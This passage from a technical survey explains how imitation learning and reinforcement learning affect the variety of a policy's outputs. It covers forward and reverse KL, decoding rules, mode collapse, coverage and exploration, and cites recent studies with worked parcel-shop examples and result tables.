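$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}$$

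*f-GAIL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains the difference between forward and reverse KL by how each weights discrepancies between the learner and the demonstrator. Forward KL weights each discrepancy by how often the demonstrator takes the action, so it heavily penalises a learner that leaves out something the demonstrator does. Reverse KL weights it by how often the learner takes the action, so the heavy penalty is for doing something the demonstrator never does.

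| Learner's policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| The staff's mix (60% apology, 30% request, 10% trace) | 0 | 0 |
| 98% apology, 1% each for the others | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Always apologise | Infinite | 0.51 |
| The staff's mix, but with a postage refund 10% of the time | 0.11 | Infinite |

Researchers describe forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking. Here, a mode is any separate peak in the distribution, not only the highest one.

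Cloning with the logarithmic loss minimises the forward version. The average loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a p(a) \log \pi(a) = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) - \sum_a p(a) \log p(a)$$

The last term depends only on the demonstrator, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the forward KL. Ke, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, show that the same holds for whole runs of a task. The forward KL reaches its minimum, zero, when the learner copies every probability exactly. A flexible model with enough data would learn to offer to trace the parcel 10% of the time, as the staff did.

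Reverse KL is also zero for an exact copy, so minimising it leads to a single mode only when the learner can't match the whole distribution. Suppose the shop's software could store just one reply. Reverse KL would be lowest for the apology (0.51), followed by the request (1.20) and the offer to trace (2.30), while forward KL would be infinite for all three. KL-control minimises a reverse KL divergence from its ideal policy, so the distinction also matters for preference training.

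### Choosing a reply from the learned probabilities

A clone that has learned the right probabilities still needs a rule for choosing a reply, called a decoding rule. The simplest is to sample, in which case a reply with a probability of 10% appears in one conversation out of ten. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely option. Other methods fall between these two. Lowering the temperature raises each probability to a power and rescales the results, which favours the more likely options. Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 90%, and samples only from those.

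The next table applies each rule to a perfect clone of the staff. The last column is for the second shop, where the apology satisfied 90% of customers and the offer to trace satisfied 20%. It assumes that the request satisfied 50%, as in the first shop.

| Decoding rule | Apology | Request | Trace | Satisfied, first shop | Satisfied, second shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60% | 30% | 10% | 36% | 71% |
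| Nucleus sampling at 90% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 30% | 77% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 27% | 81% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 90% |

The clone is the same in every row, so the loss of variety comes entirely from the decoding rule. Even nucleus sampling, which is much milder than greedy decoding, removes the best reply in the first shop. In the second shop, the same narrowing helps, because the staff's most common reply was also their best. A similar effect may explain why Henderson and colleagues' imitation policy outperformed the booking systems it copied.

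Some losses instead train the policy to give only the most common reply. If a developer scores a policy by how often its reply exactly matches the recorded one, the expected score is $\sum_a p(a)\pi(a)$. Sampling from the staff's mix would match 46% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2$), and always apologising would match 60% of the time. Exact matching therefore rewards dropping the less common replies, whereas the logarithmic loss grows without limit as their probabilities under the policy approach zero.

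### Averaging between modes

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a clone can also fail by doing something that no demonstrator did. Ke and colleagues give the example of drivers who pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. If the clone's policy is a single bell curve of fixed width, cloning centres it between the two routes, and the car drives into the obstacle.

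Suppose half the drivers pass about one metre to the left of the obstacle's centre and half about one metre to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres within each group. The learner's policy is a bell curve with the same standard deviation, and training can adjust only its centre.

| Where the learner aims | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| At the obstacle | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| One metre to one side | 10.4 | 0.7 |

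Forward KL is lower for a policy that aims at the obstacle than for one that passes on the left, because passing on the left gives almost no probability to what half the drivers did. Reverse KL is lower for a policy that passes on either side. More data wouldn't help the clone, since the error comes from the shape of the policy. Fitting the policy's width as well wouldn't help much. The best fit would still be centred on the obstacle, with a standard deviation of about 1.04 metres, and would pass within half a metre of the centre 37% of the time, compared with about 5% for the drivers.

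A policy that predicts a single action by minimising squared error, like Guillen-Perez's driving clone, has the same weakness, because the average action has the lowest squared error. Language models mostly avoid this problem because they assign a separate probability to each token, so they can represent a choice between "left" and "right" without averaging the two.

### Copying one mode on purpose

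Ke and colleagues argue that when a policy can't copy everything, copying one mode well is often better. In their simplest test, there were three actions, and the expert chose the first or second with equal probability and never the third. The learner had to pick one of three policies: always take the first action, always take the second, or take each of those 28% of the time and the third 44% of the time.

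Another measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and compares each distribution with the average of the two. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) minimises it by training a second network to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. The values below follow from the definitions.

| Policy | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | Infinite | 0.22 | 0.69 |
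| The mixture | 0.58 | 0.18 | Infinite |

Minimizing either forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence selects the mixture, even though its most frequent action is one the expert never took. Minimizing reverse KL selects a policy that copies half of what the expert did and takes no actions the expert didn't take.

The second test used a grid of nine squares with an undesirable square in the centre, which the expert avoided by going round either side. The researchers added some randomness to the learner's control and movements, then checked every available policy. The best policy under reverse KL followed one of the expert's routes, while the best policies under the other two measures went between the routes. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained policies gradually instead of checking them all.

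The larger experiments by Ke and colleagues provide less evidence about modes because, as the researchers point out, the demonstrations came from trained policies that each had only one way of doing the task. They compared the reverse KL method with GAIL on six simulated robots. The two performed similarly on a humanoid, a reaching arm and a two-legged walker, and reverse KL scored higher on the other three. Both methods kept getting stuck until the researchers added some of the true reward, with a weight of 0.2, so this was no longer pure imitation. Zhang and colleagues found that neither method's divergence was ideal on a similar walking task. GAIL and the reverse KL method reached between 30% and 70% of the expert's reward, while a method that learned its own divergence reached 80% to 95%.

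Reverse KL is harder to use than forward KL when only recorded demonstrations are available. Forward KL needs only the recorded actions, but reverse KL averages over the learner's own behaviour, so the learner has to act during training, and training also requires an estimate of how likely the expert would have been to act the same way. Ke and colleagues' main method runs the learner repeatedly, and their refinements also ask the expert about the situations the learner reaches. They acknowledge that an accurate estimate from demonstrations alone might need exponentially many of them.

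The safety argument also requires each mode to be acceptable on its own. Passing an obstacle on either side is fine, so always going left does no harm. But in the parcel shop, copying only the largest mode would send everyone the reply that customers like least.

### Diffusion and flow policies

Developers can also avoid averaging by using a policy that can represent several peaks. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, lists several older options. Developers can divide each action into bins and predict a probability for each bin, although this loses precision and may separate movements that need to be coordinated, such as steering and braking. They can also combine several bell curves, add a hidden variable that selects a style of behaviour, or train a network to score candidate actions.

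Many recent robot policies instead use diffusion or a related method called flow. During training, a flow model receives a recorded action mixed with random noise and learns which direction leads from the noise to the action. To act, it starts from fresh noise and moves in small steps towards a plausible action. Depending on the starting noise, the policy can pass on the left or the right without aiming for the middle.

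Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, confirmed this on simple data in which the expert behaved in two ways in the same situation. The flow policy learned both behaviours, and a policy trained with squared error learned something in between. But on 28 standard robot benchmarks, with the same network designs for both kinds of policy, flow was more than 5% better on only a handful. These were tasks that required high precision, such as hanging up a tool, rather than tasks with several good solutions.

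To test whether the flow policies were using separate modes, the researchers sampled 64 starting points in each situation and had the robot perform the average of the resulting actions. If some actions went left and others right, averaging them should have sharply reduced the robot's success. The table shows the success scores.

| Task | Normal sampling | Average of 64 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.97 | 0.95 |
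| Kitchen tasks | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Hanging a tool | 0.80 | 0.76 |

They also replaced the human demonstrations for the tool task with ones from a policy that always acted the same way in the same situation. The flow policy still outperformed the squared-error one, scoring 0.72 to its 0.64. On the human data, the scores were 0.78 and 0.58. The smaller gap suggests that varied human behaviour accounted for only part of the flow policy's advantage.

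Pan and colleagues think the modes are missing because robot observations are so detailed that two demonstrations rarely start from nearly the same one. A policy can then learn to go left from one position and right from a slightly different one. This also explains why squared-error policies completed the kitchen tasks in about as many different orders as flow policies did. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) similarly found few separate modes in standard simulated benchmarks, where squared-error policies remained competitive. Averaging is a real failure, but it is less common in published robot tests than the obstacle example suggests.

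Expressive policies can also lose some of the demonstrated behaviours. The same paper shows that a policy must turn small differences in noise into large differences in action to keep two behaviours separate, so training methods that enforce smoothness tend to merge or suppress them. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that ordinary diffusion policies favoured some demonstrated behaviours over others, and presents a training method that restores the balance. On two real tasks, its robot used each of two demonstrated hand choices equally often, but its success rate fell from 75% to 60% when putting fruit on a plate and from 100% to 90% when putting a can in a bin. Performance barely changed on three simpler simulated tasks. Greater variety can lower performance because a robot may be worse at the behaviours it previously used less often.

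### Stock replies and repetition

The belief that imitation leads to bland behaviour comes in large part from early neural chatbots. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li et al., 2016) describes how these systems answered all sorts of messages with phrases like "I don't know". The training data contained many such replies, but searching for the single most probable reply made the problem much worse.

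If 1,000 people answer "What should I do tonight?", 50 might write exactly "I don't know" while the other 950 each write a different suggestion. The most probable reply would then be "I don't know", at 5%, because each suggestion has a probability of only 0.1%. A perfect clone that samples its replies would make a suggestion 95% of the time, but one that always picks the most probable whole reply would never make one. The most probable reply can therefore be quite unusual, because there are far more ways to say something specific than to say nothing much.

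Li and colleagues lowered the score of phrases that would fit almost anywhere by subtracting part of a reply's general log-probability from its log-probability given the message. This changes how the system chooses replies without requiring new demonstrations.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) showed a different problem in longer texts, where language models could fall into endless repetition when the software searched for highly probable text. A biased coin gives some idea of why. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but its probability is less than one in $10^{22}$. Real sequences contain many less likely outcomes, and so does human writing. A model that has just repeated a phrase also gives a higher probability to repeating it again.

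Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling as a solution, which preserves much of the variety that greedy decoding removes but leaves out the many very unlikely tokens that can derail a text. Chatbots that sample this way don't always give their most probable answer, so the old examples are poor evidence of how they behave.

### Diversity after supervised fine-tuning

Sampling can't restore variety that a model lost during training. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) tested six language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 machine-written instructions and responses, then repeated the experiment with 57,400 highly rated responses from another collection.

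The models then wrote endings for 100 short stories and answered 129 short prompts, ten times each. Klypa and Cherednichenko used nucleus sampling at 90%, with the same settings before and after training. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how much wording the ten responses share from 0 to 100, so a lower score means more variety. The table also includes TOFU, their own modified loss.

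| Model | Stories: before / after / TOFU | Prompts: before / after / TOFU |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 / 22.5 / 12.7 | 12.7 / 44.5 / 21.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 / 24.5 / 11.9 | 13.9 / 45.0 / 21.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 / 23.8 / 10.8 | 8.4 / 35.9 / 16.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 / 22.6 / 11.2 | 12.2 / 44.5 / 20.9 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9 / 22.3 / 12.7 | 31.5 / 44.9 / 24.1 |
| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 / 24.8 / 12.4 | 17.6 / 46.6 / 21.8 |

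Ordinary fine-tuning increased the overlap between answers to prompts for all six models, and roughly doubled the overlap between stories for five of them. The exception was Qwen-3, which before fine-tuning kept reasoning through the task step by step instead of finishing the story, apparently because of its earlier training.

Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two causes. The first is that fine-tuning on a small dataset fits the model to the most frequent kinds of response but not to rarer ones. The second is forgetting, in which fine-tuning erodes the wider range of language the model learned in pretraining.

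They tested these explanations with two existing losses. Focal loss gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts badly, so it should reduce neglect. GEM limits how confident the model becomes, so it should reduce forgetting. For Mistral, focal loss lowered the overlap between answers to prompts from 44.5 to 29.3, GEM lowered it to 27.7, and TOFU, which combines the two, lowered it to 21.2. A language model acting as judge rated the TOFU answers 4.0 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.2 after ordinary fine-tuning.

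Both remedies work, but this is only indirect evidence for the causes. GEM trains the model so that a sharpened version of its probabilities fits the data, which leaves the unsharpened probabilities flatter than those in the data. With a typical setting, a fully trained GEM model of the parcel shop would send 55% apologies, 32% requests and 13% offers to trace. Its replies would be more varied than the staff's even if neglect and forgetting had played no part.

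Testing whether cloning favours the mode also requires comparing the model with the people or systems it imitates. Klypa and Cherednichenko instead compared each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, whose output was varied partly because it was less coherent. The judge's average rating for Llama's stories, for instance, rose from 3.5 to 4.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. If the demonstrations are more uniform than the model's original output, a faithful copy of them should be more uniform too.

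### Comparing a model with the people it imitates

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, made that comparison. They measured the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical:

$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

The shop's staff have a collision probability of 0.46, the same as if they chose evenly among 2.2 replies. A clone that always apologised would have a collision probability of 1. Dividing the model's collision probability by the demonstrators' gives a ratio above 1 if the model is too uniform and below 1 if it is too varied.

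Averaged over many training runs, the difference between the two figures has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(\pi)] - C(p) = \text{variance} + \|b\|^2 + 2\sum_a p(a)\,b(a)$$

where $b(a)$ is the average error in the model's probability for each response. The variance and the squared error can only make the model more uniform. The last term can push in either direction. It is negative, for example, if the model begins with its probability spread thinly over many tokens and hasn't yet learned which ones are common.

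The variance term shows how a small dataset can make a clone repetitive even if training doesn't favour the most common reply. Suppose many shops each train a clone on one randomly chosen reply. Across the shops, 60% of clones would send the apology, 30% the request and 10% the offer to trace, so the average would be right, but each clone would always send the one reply it was trained on. If each clone instead copied the proportions in ten replies, the expected collision probability would be 0.51, and with 100 replies it would be 0.465, close to the true 0.46.

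Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap can't exceed the square root of the forward KL divergence:

$$|C(p) - C(\pi)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)}$$

Cloning minimises forward KL, so a good enough clone must have about the right amount of variety. The guarantee is weaker for long responses because the divergence adds up over tokens. If the divergence averages 0.01 nats per token, the gap is at most 0.1 for a single token, but over 100 tokens the limit is 1, which rules nothing out.

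The researchers tested these predictions on three large opinion surveys. They gave four language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters a description of a demographic group and a multiple-choice question, and compared the spread of the model's answers with that of real respondents. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave answers that were clearly too uniform, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples, the median was within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey.

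Fine-tuning on small datasets sometimes moved a model further from the human level. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started near that level, but on one survey its ratio rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning before coming back down. In a separate test on computer programs, two models began with solutions that were too varied and two with solutions that were too similar. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level.

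Surveys suit this kind of learning unusually well, because each question has a short list of answers and many people answer it. Instruction datasets often have only one response per prompt, so a model has to learn from other prompts how much its answers should vary. The collision probability also measures only how varied the answers are, so a clone that offered to trace the parcel 60% of the time and apologised 10% of the time would score 0.46, the same as the staff, even though it behaved very differently.

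The choice of demonstrations can also determine when a model loses variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3, an openly documented language model, through the stages of training. The versions trained to reason on a narrow set of worked solutions lost more variety during supervised fine-tuning, whereas the version trained to follow instructions lost more during direct preference optimisation. Making the reasoning models answer without writing out their reasoning didn't restore the variety, which suggests that the loss was in the models themselves and not in the format of their answers.

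## Whether imitation leaves too little variety for exploration

Developers often start reinforcement learning from a clone, but a policy can't learn the value of an action by trial if it never takes that action. If the parcel shop's software never offers to trace a parcel, no customer will react to the offer, however many conversations the software has.

A reply with a tiny probability can be almost as hard to find by sampling as one with zero probability. Suppose a developer samples eight replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and the model gives the best kind of reply a probability of one in a million. That kind of reply has about an 8% chance of appearing even once among the 80,000 samples.

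### Demonstrator action coverage

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, judge whether a clone is varied enough by comparing it with its demonstrator. A policy $\pi$ has demonstrator action coverage $\gamma$ if

$$\pi(a \mid s) \ge \gamma\, \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the demonstrator's policy. If the shop's staff offer to trace a parcel 10% of the time and the clone does so 2% of the time, $\gamma$ is at most 0.2. The clone then needs about five times as many conversations as the staff to produce one such offer.

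With few demonstrations, coverage can easily be zero. An action that the expert takes 10% of the time has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of not appearing in ten demonstrations. A clone that copies the observed frequencies then gives that action a probability of zero, and practice can't raise it above zero.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that imitation can leave too little variety for later improvement. For any $\epsilon$ up to 1/8, they describe tasks on which, given fewer than $1/(20\epsilon)$ demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that no policy using only the clone's actions comes within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's reward. They also describe a pair of tasks on which running the clone never yields enough information to do well on both. However many trials the learner runs, its expected reward is at least 0.5 below the best policy's on one of the two.

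The theorem applies only to quite small datasets, with fewer than five demonstrations for a loss of 0.01 and fewer than 50 for a loss of 0.001. The risk it identifies therefore concerns rare but necessary actions, and is smaller for a large archive of common ones.

Making the clone act at random some of the time would add variety, but it would also cause mistakes on steps the clone would otherwise get right. In a 100-step task with ten possible actions at each step, only one of which is safe, a clone that acted at random on 1% of steps would fail in about 60% of runs. Acting at random on one step in 10,000 would cut the failures to under 1%, but the clone would then try any particular action by chance only once in 100,000 steps. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. If the noisy clone must perform about as well as an ordinary one, the permitted noise shrinks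 as the dataset grows, and on some tasks the coverage shrinks with it.

### Posterior behavioural cloning

Their alternative adds variety only where the demonstrations leave the expert's behaviour uncertain. It starts by assuming that every possible policy for the demonstrator is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the data. The average of the policies that remain plausible, called the posterior mean, has a simple formula when there are $A$ possible actions:

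$$\frac{\text{times the action appeared} + 1}{\text{demonstrations in this situation} + A}$$

Suppose the shop has only ten recorded replies, none of which offers to trace the parcel.

| Reply | Times sent | Ordinary clone | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock apology | 7 | 70% | 8/13 (62%) |
| Request for the order number | 3 | 30% | 4/13 (31%) |
| Offer to trace the parcel | 0 | 0% | 1/13 (8%) |

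With the full 100 replies, the posterior mean would be 59%, 30% and 11%, almost the same as the staff's mix. The extra variety fades as evidence accumulates. The formula also gives some probability to actions that the staff never take. If a postage refund were a fourth option, it would get 1/14 after ten replies and 1/104 after 100. The shop could then discover something its staff never tried, but a terrible fourth option would get the same probability.

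Posterior behavioural cloning mixes a small amount of this policy with the ordinary clone. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture's guaranteed performance is of the same order as the clone's. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its coverage of rare actions is roughly $1/(A+H)$, where $H$ is the number of steps. No method that keeps the clone's guarantee can achieve coverage much better than $1/A$.

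A robot's movements are continuous, so the researchers cannot count actions. Instead, they train many networks on random resamples of the demonstrations and measure how much the networks' predictions differ. They add noise to each recorded action in proportion to that disagreement, then train a diffusion policy to imitate the noisy actions. This stage needs no rewards.

They tested it on simulated robot arms, including 16 kitchen tasks that a single policy had to learn from camera images. After cloning, they ran each policy 2,000 times and used the successes and failures to train a network to estimate the value of actions. The robot then sampled several actions at each step and performed the one with the highest estimate. Each cell gives the success rate, in per cent, before and after this further learning.

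| Task | Ordinary clone | Clone with uniform noise | Posterior clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 71.0 / 68.1 | 68.0 / 76.1 | 69.7 / 81.3 |
| Moving a can | 43.1 / 76.9 | 42.3 / 82.4 | 44.7 / 84.5 |
| Fitting a square nut | 17.9 / 54.4 | 17.8 / 54.2 | 18.1 / 56.8 |
| 16 kitchen tasks | 22.2 / 36.3 | 20.9 / 47.6 | 23.5 / 63.4 |

The three kinds of clone had about the same success rate before further learning, so initial success did not predict how much each would improve. The posterior clone's advantage was largest on the kitchen tasks and small on the nut task. Uniform noise helped more than one might expect from the theory, though it slightly lowered initial performance.

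On a real robot arm, the researchers cloned ten human demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, then allowed 100 practice runs on each of two tasks. The ordinary clone improved from 3 to 5 successes in 20 attempts at the corn task, and from 2 to 10 at picking up a banana. The posterior clone improved from 7 to 13 and from 4 to 16. Twenty attempts are too few for precise estimates, but the differences agree with the simulations.

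A further test on the cube task complicates this explanation. The researchers used one clone to collect the practice data and another to propose actions afterwards. The robot succeeded 82.7% of the time with data from the ordinary clone and proposals from the posterior clone, which was as good as using the posterior clone for both. With the roles reversed, it succeeded only 29.4% of the time. The benefit on this task came from having a wider choice of actions after practice, since the ordinary clone had explored well enough.

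### Preparing language models for reinforcement learning

Language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, but fine-tuning can still make useful responses too rare to find. Cross-entropy, the loss that cloning minimises and the usual measure of a clone's quality, can miss this.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose measuring coverage by the share of responses from the training distribution that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than that distribution does. They prove that this share determines how well sampling about $N$ responses and keeping the best can work. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. This can happen because KL divergence is an average, so a model can lower it by predicting common responses a little better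 while nearly losing a few rare ones.

In the same paper, Chen, Huang and colleagues also defend imitation, proving that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage and that coverage improves with data faster than cross-entropy does. The missing offer to trace shows how this fits with the robot results. A clone that never makes the offer has an infinite forward KL divergence from the staff, yet it fails to cover only 10% of the replies they send. That gap is modest on average, but in this shop the missing 10% is the best reply.

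Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, tried to preserve variety during supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the probability $p$ of each recorded token towards 1. SED-SFT adds a penalty of $(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, but only where the model's two most likely tokens have a fairly low combined probability, meaning the text could reasonably continue in several ways. At $p = 0.9$, the penalty cancels about 72% of the push towards 1. Elsewhere, for example in the middle of a calculation, training is unchanged.

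They fine-tuned two models on 20,000 examples, then trained them by reinforcement learning on 2,069 mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on eight mathematics tests before and after reinforcement learning. It also includes GEM, which limits the model's confidence everywhere, and DFT, which gives more weight to tokens the model already predicts well. The last column shows how much the Llama model's answers overlap with one another after fine-tuning.

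| Fine-tuning method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Overlap (Self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.3 / 56.0 | 22.3 / 35.7 | 43.1 |
| DFT | 54.2 / 55.4 | 25.4 / 31.0 | 51.3 |
| GEM | 40.9 / 55.5 | 20.6 / 32.7 | 38.5 |
| SED-SFT | 42.3 / 57.2 | 22.0 / 37.7 | 35.6 |

DFT produced the best models before reinforcement learning, but those models then improved the least. SED-SFT started slightly below ordinary fine-tuning and finished 1.2 and 2.1 points above it. Variety isn't enough by itself, since GEM gave more varied answers than the ordinary fine-tuned model and still finished lower. SED-SFT's advantage also depends on its settings. Of the six settings that Chen, Liu and Meng tried on Llama, two were clearly better than ordinary fine-tuning, two were about equal and two were worse.

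Other studies also find that a good score after fine-tuning is a poor predictor of the result after reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that repeating a small set of examples many times can raise the first score without reliably improving the second. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), models that had more than 20 steps of general fine-tuning gained substantially less from reinforcement learning, and models that skipped fine-tuning gained the most. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a more varied starting model improved slowly at first but later overtook one with ordinary fine-tuning.

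However, a model that scores well before reinforcement learning can also score well after it. *PriFT* (2026) uses the pretrained model to guide fine-tuning and reports good scores at both stages. After reinforcement learning, its smaller model beat the best alternative by 3.7 points in average accuracy and by 5.7 points in the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

### How rewards narrow behaviour

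Reinforcement learning can also reduce variety. For instance, people found Jaques and colleagues' reward-trained chatbots less varied than the imitation-trained one. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising expected reward causes this loss of variety and would do so even with perfect exploration.

Their argument uses a policy that chooses directly between outcomes. Each outcome $i$ has a score $z_i$, and its probability $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$. The expected reward is $J = \sum_i p_i r_i$, and its slope with respect to one score is

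$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

The quantity in brackets is the outcome's advantage, $a_i$, or how much better it is than the policy's average. Training that follows this slope changes the balance between two outcomes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one therefore grows faster. Suppose a problem has two correct answers worth 1 and a wrong one worth 0, and the model starts with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The log of the ratio between their probabilities grows at first at a rate of $0.2 \times (0.5 - 0.3) = 0.04$. Continuing the calculation gives these probabilities.

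| Wrong answer | First correct answer | Second correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 1% | 78% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 3.5% |

The second answer gradually disappears, although it is as good as the first. But each of the last two rows takes about nine times as long to reach as the row above it, because the advantage of being correct shrinks as the wrong answer becomes rare. With no wrong answer, both advantages would be zero and the ratio would stay constant. The exponential growth that Sinha and colleagues describe doesn't occur here, and a developer who stopped at 99% accuracy would still have a model that gives both answers.

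The drift comes from training steps that multiply each answer's update by its current probability. Blaming expected reward alone is also a little misleading, because every split between the two correct answers earns the same reward, so the objective neither rewards nor penalizes variety.

The effect appears in experiments. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded goals. The learner could reach one by 35 paths and the other by seven. They trained it with GRPO, a popular method that samples a group of attempts and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The learner found both goals early on, but ended up going to the one with 35 paths nearly every time, even with a bonus for varied actions.

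Their remedy divides the reward for each outcome by how often that outcome occurs in the group. In theory, each outcome's probability then becomes proportional to its reward, so the two correct answers above would get 50% each. In tests where a language model had to find many valid answers to the same problem, the share it found rose from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% for logical rules. The method requires outcomes that a program can recognise and count. It also keeps mediocre outcomes. With the parcel shop's satisfaction rates as rewards, a model trained this way would offer to trace the parcel 56% of the time and satisfy 69% of customers, whereas always making the offer would satisfy 90%.

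But reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for leaving the reference model (KL-control). *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ideal policy under this penalty keeps the reference model's ratio between two answers with equal rewards, which is 5 to 3 in the example above. If imitation left the reference model 99 times as likely to give one correct answer as another, the ideal policy would keep that imbalance, however weak the penalty.

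Small differences in reward can also have large effects. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of an answer with a reward of 1 over one with a reward of 0.9 by about 22,000. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of rarer good answers so that the ideal policy gives all good answers the same probability.

### Measurements and remedies since 2025

Most measurements come from mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Researchers compare Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, Pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

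Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through its problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average Pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They attribute this to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If it solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, it is almost certain to solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can't raise Pass@256 but still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often.

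When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, Pass@256 on difficult tests rose above that of the original model. With no correct answers to reinforce, this training could only make the failed attempts less likely. Their full method estimates how much each problem can still contribute to Pass@k and concentrates on those with more to contribute.

They also found that, after ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but stopped solving a larger number of others. This doesn't prove that the model acquired new abilities, because the original could have failed 256 times in a row even with a success rate of around 1%. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) argue instead in *SAGE* that standard methods can't make a correct solution common enough to find if the reference model hardly ever produces it. They change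 the reference distribution so that the penalty favours less familiar lines of reasoning. According to them, simply dropping the penalty leads models to exploit flaws in the reward.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared all the answers a model gave during reinforcement learning with the same number of answers from the untrained model. The model in training solved questions faster at first, but eventually solved fewer of the training questions than the untrained model did. Concentrating on solutions to some questions also made it give fewer different answers to questions it had never solved, for which it had received no useful reward.

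The untrained model gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, so Song and colleagues could count them and reward rare ones. A simple bonus for rare answers helped the model solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve its test results. Versions that also discouraged frequently repeated answers did better on both accuracy and variety.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the narrowing. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) blame reverse KL divergence and add a term that matches the probabilities of a group of answers to their rewards. This raised solution quality on hard optimisation problems from 40.1% to 43.9%. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also recommends replacing the reverse KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that switching to forward KL doesn't reliably help, because the size of the rewards and the strength of the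 penalty matter more.

In the worst cases, accuracy collapses too. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) saw accuracy fall suddenly late in training with three common methods, and with two kinds of penalty meant to keep the model near its starting point. Their remedy is to suggest several solution methods for each problem in advance and stop any one of them from dominating. It improved on strong alternatives by up to 13.4 percentage points.

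### How much of the narrowing comes from imitation

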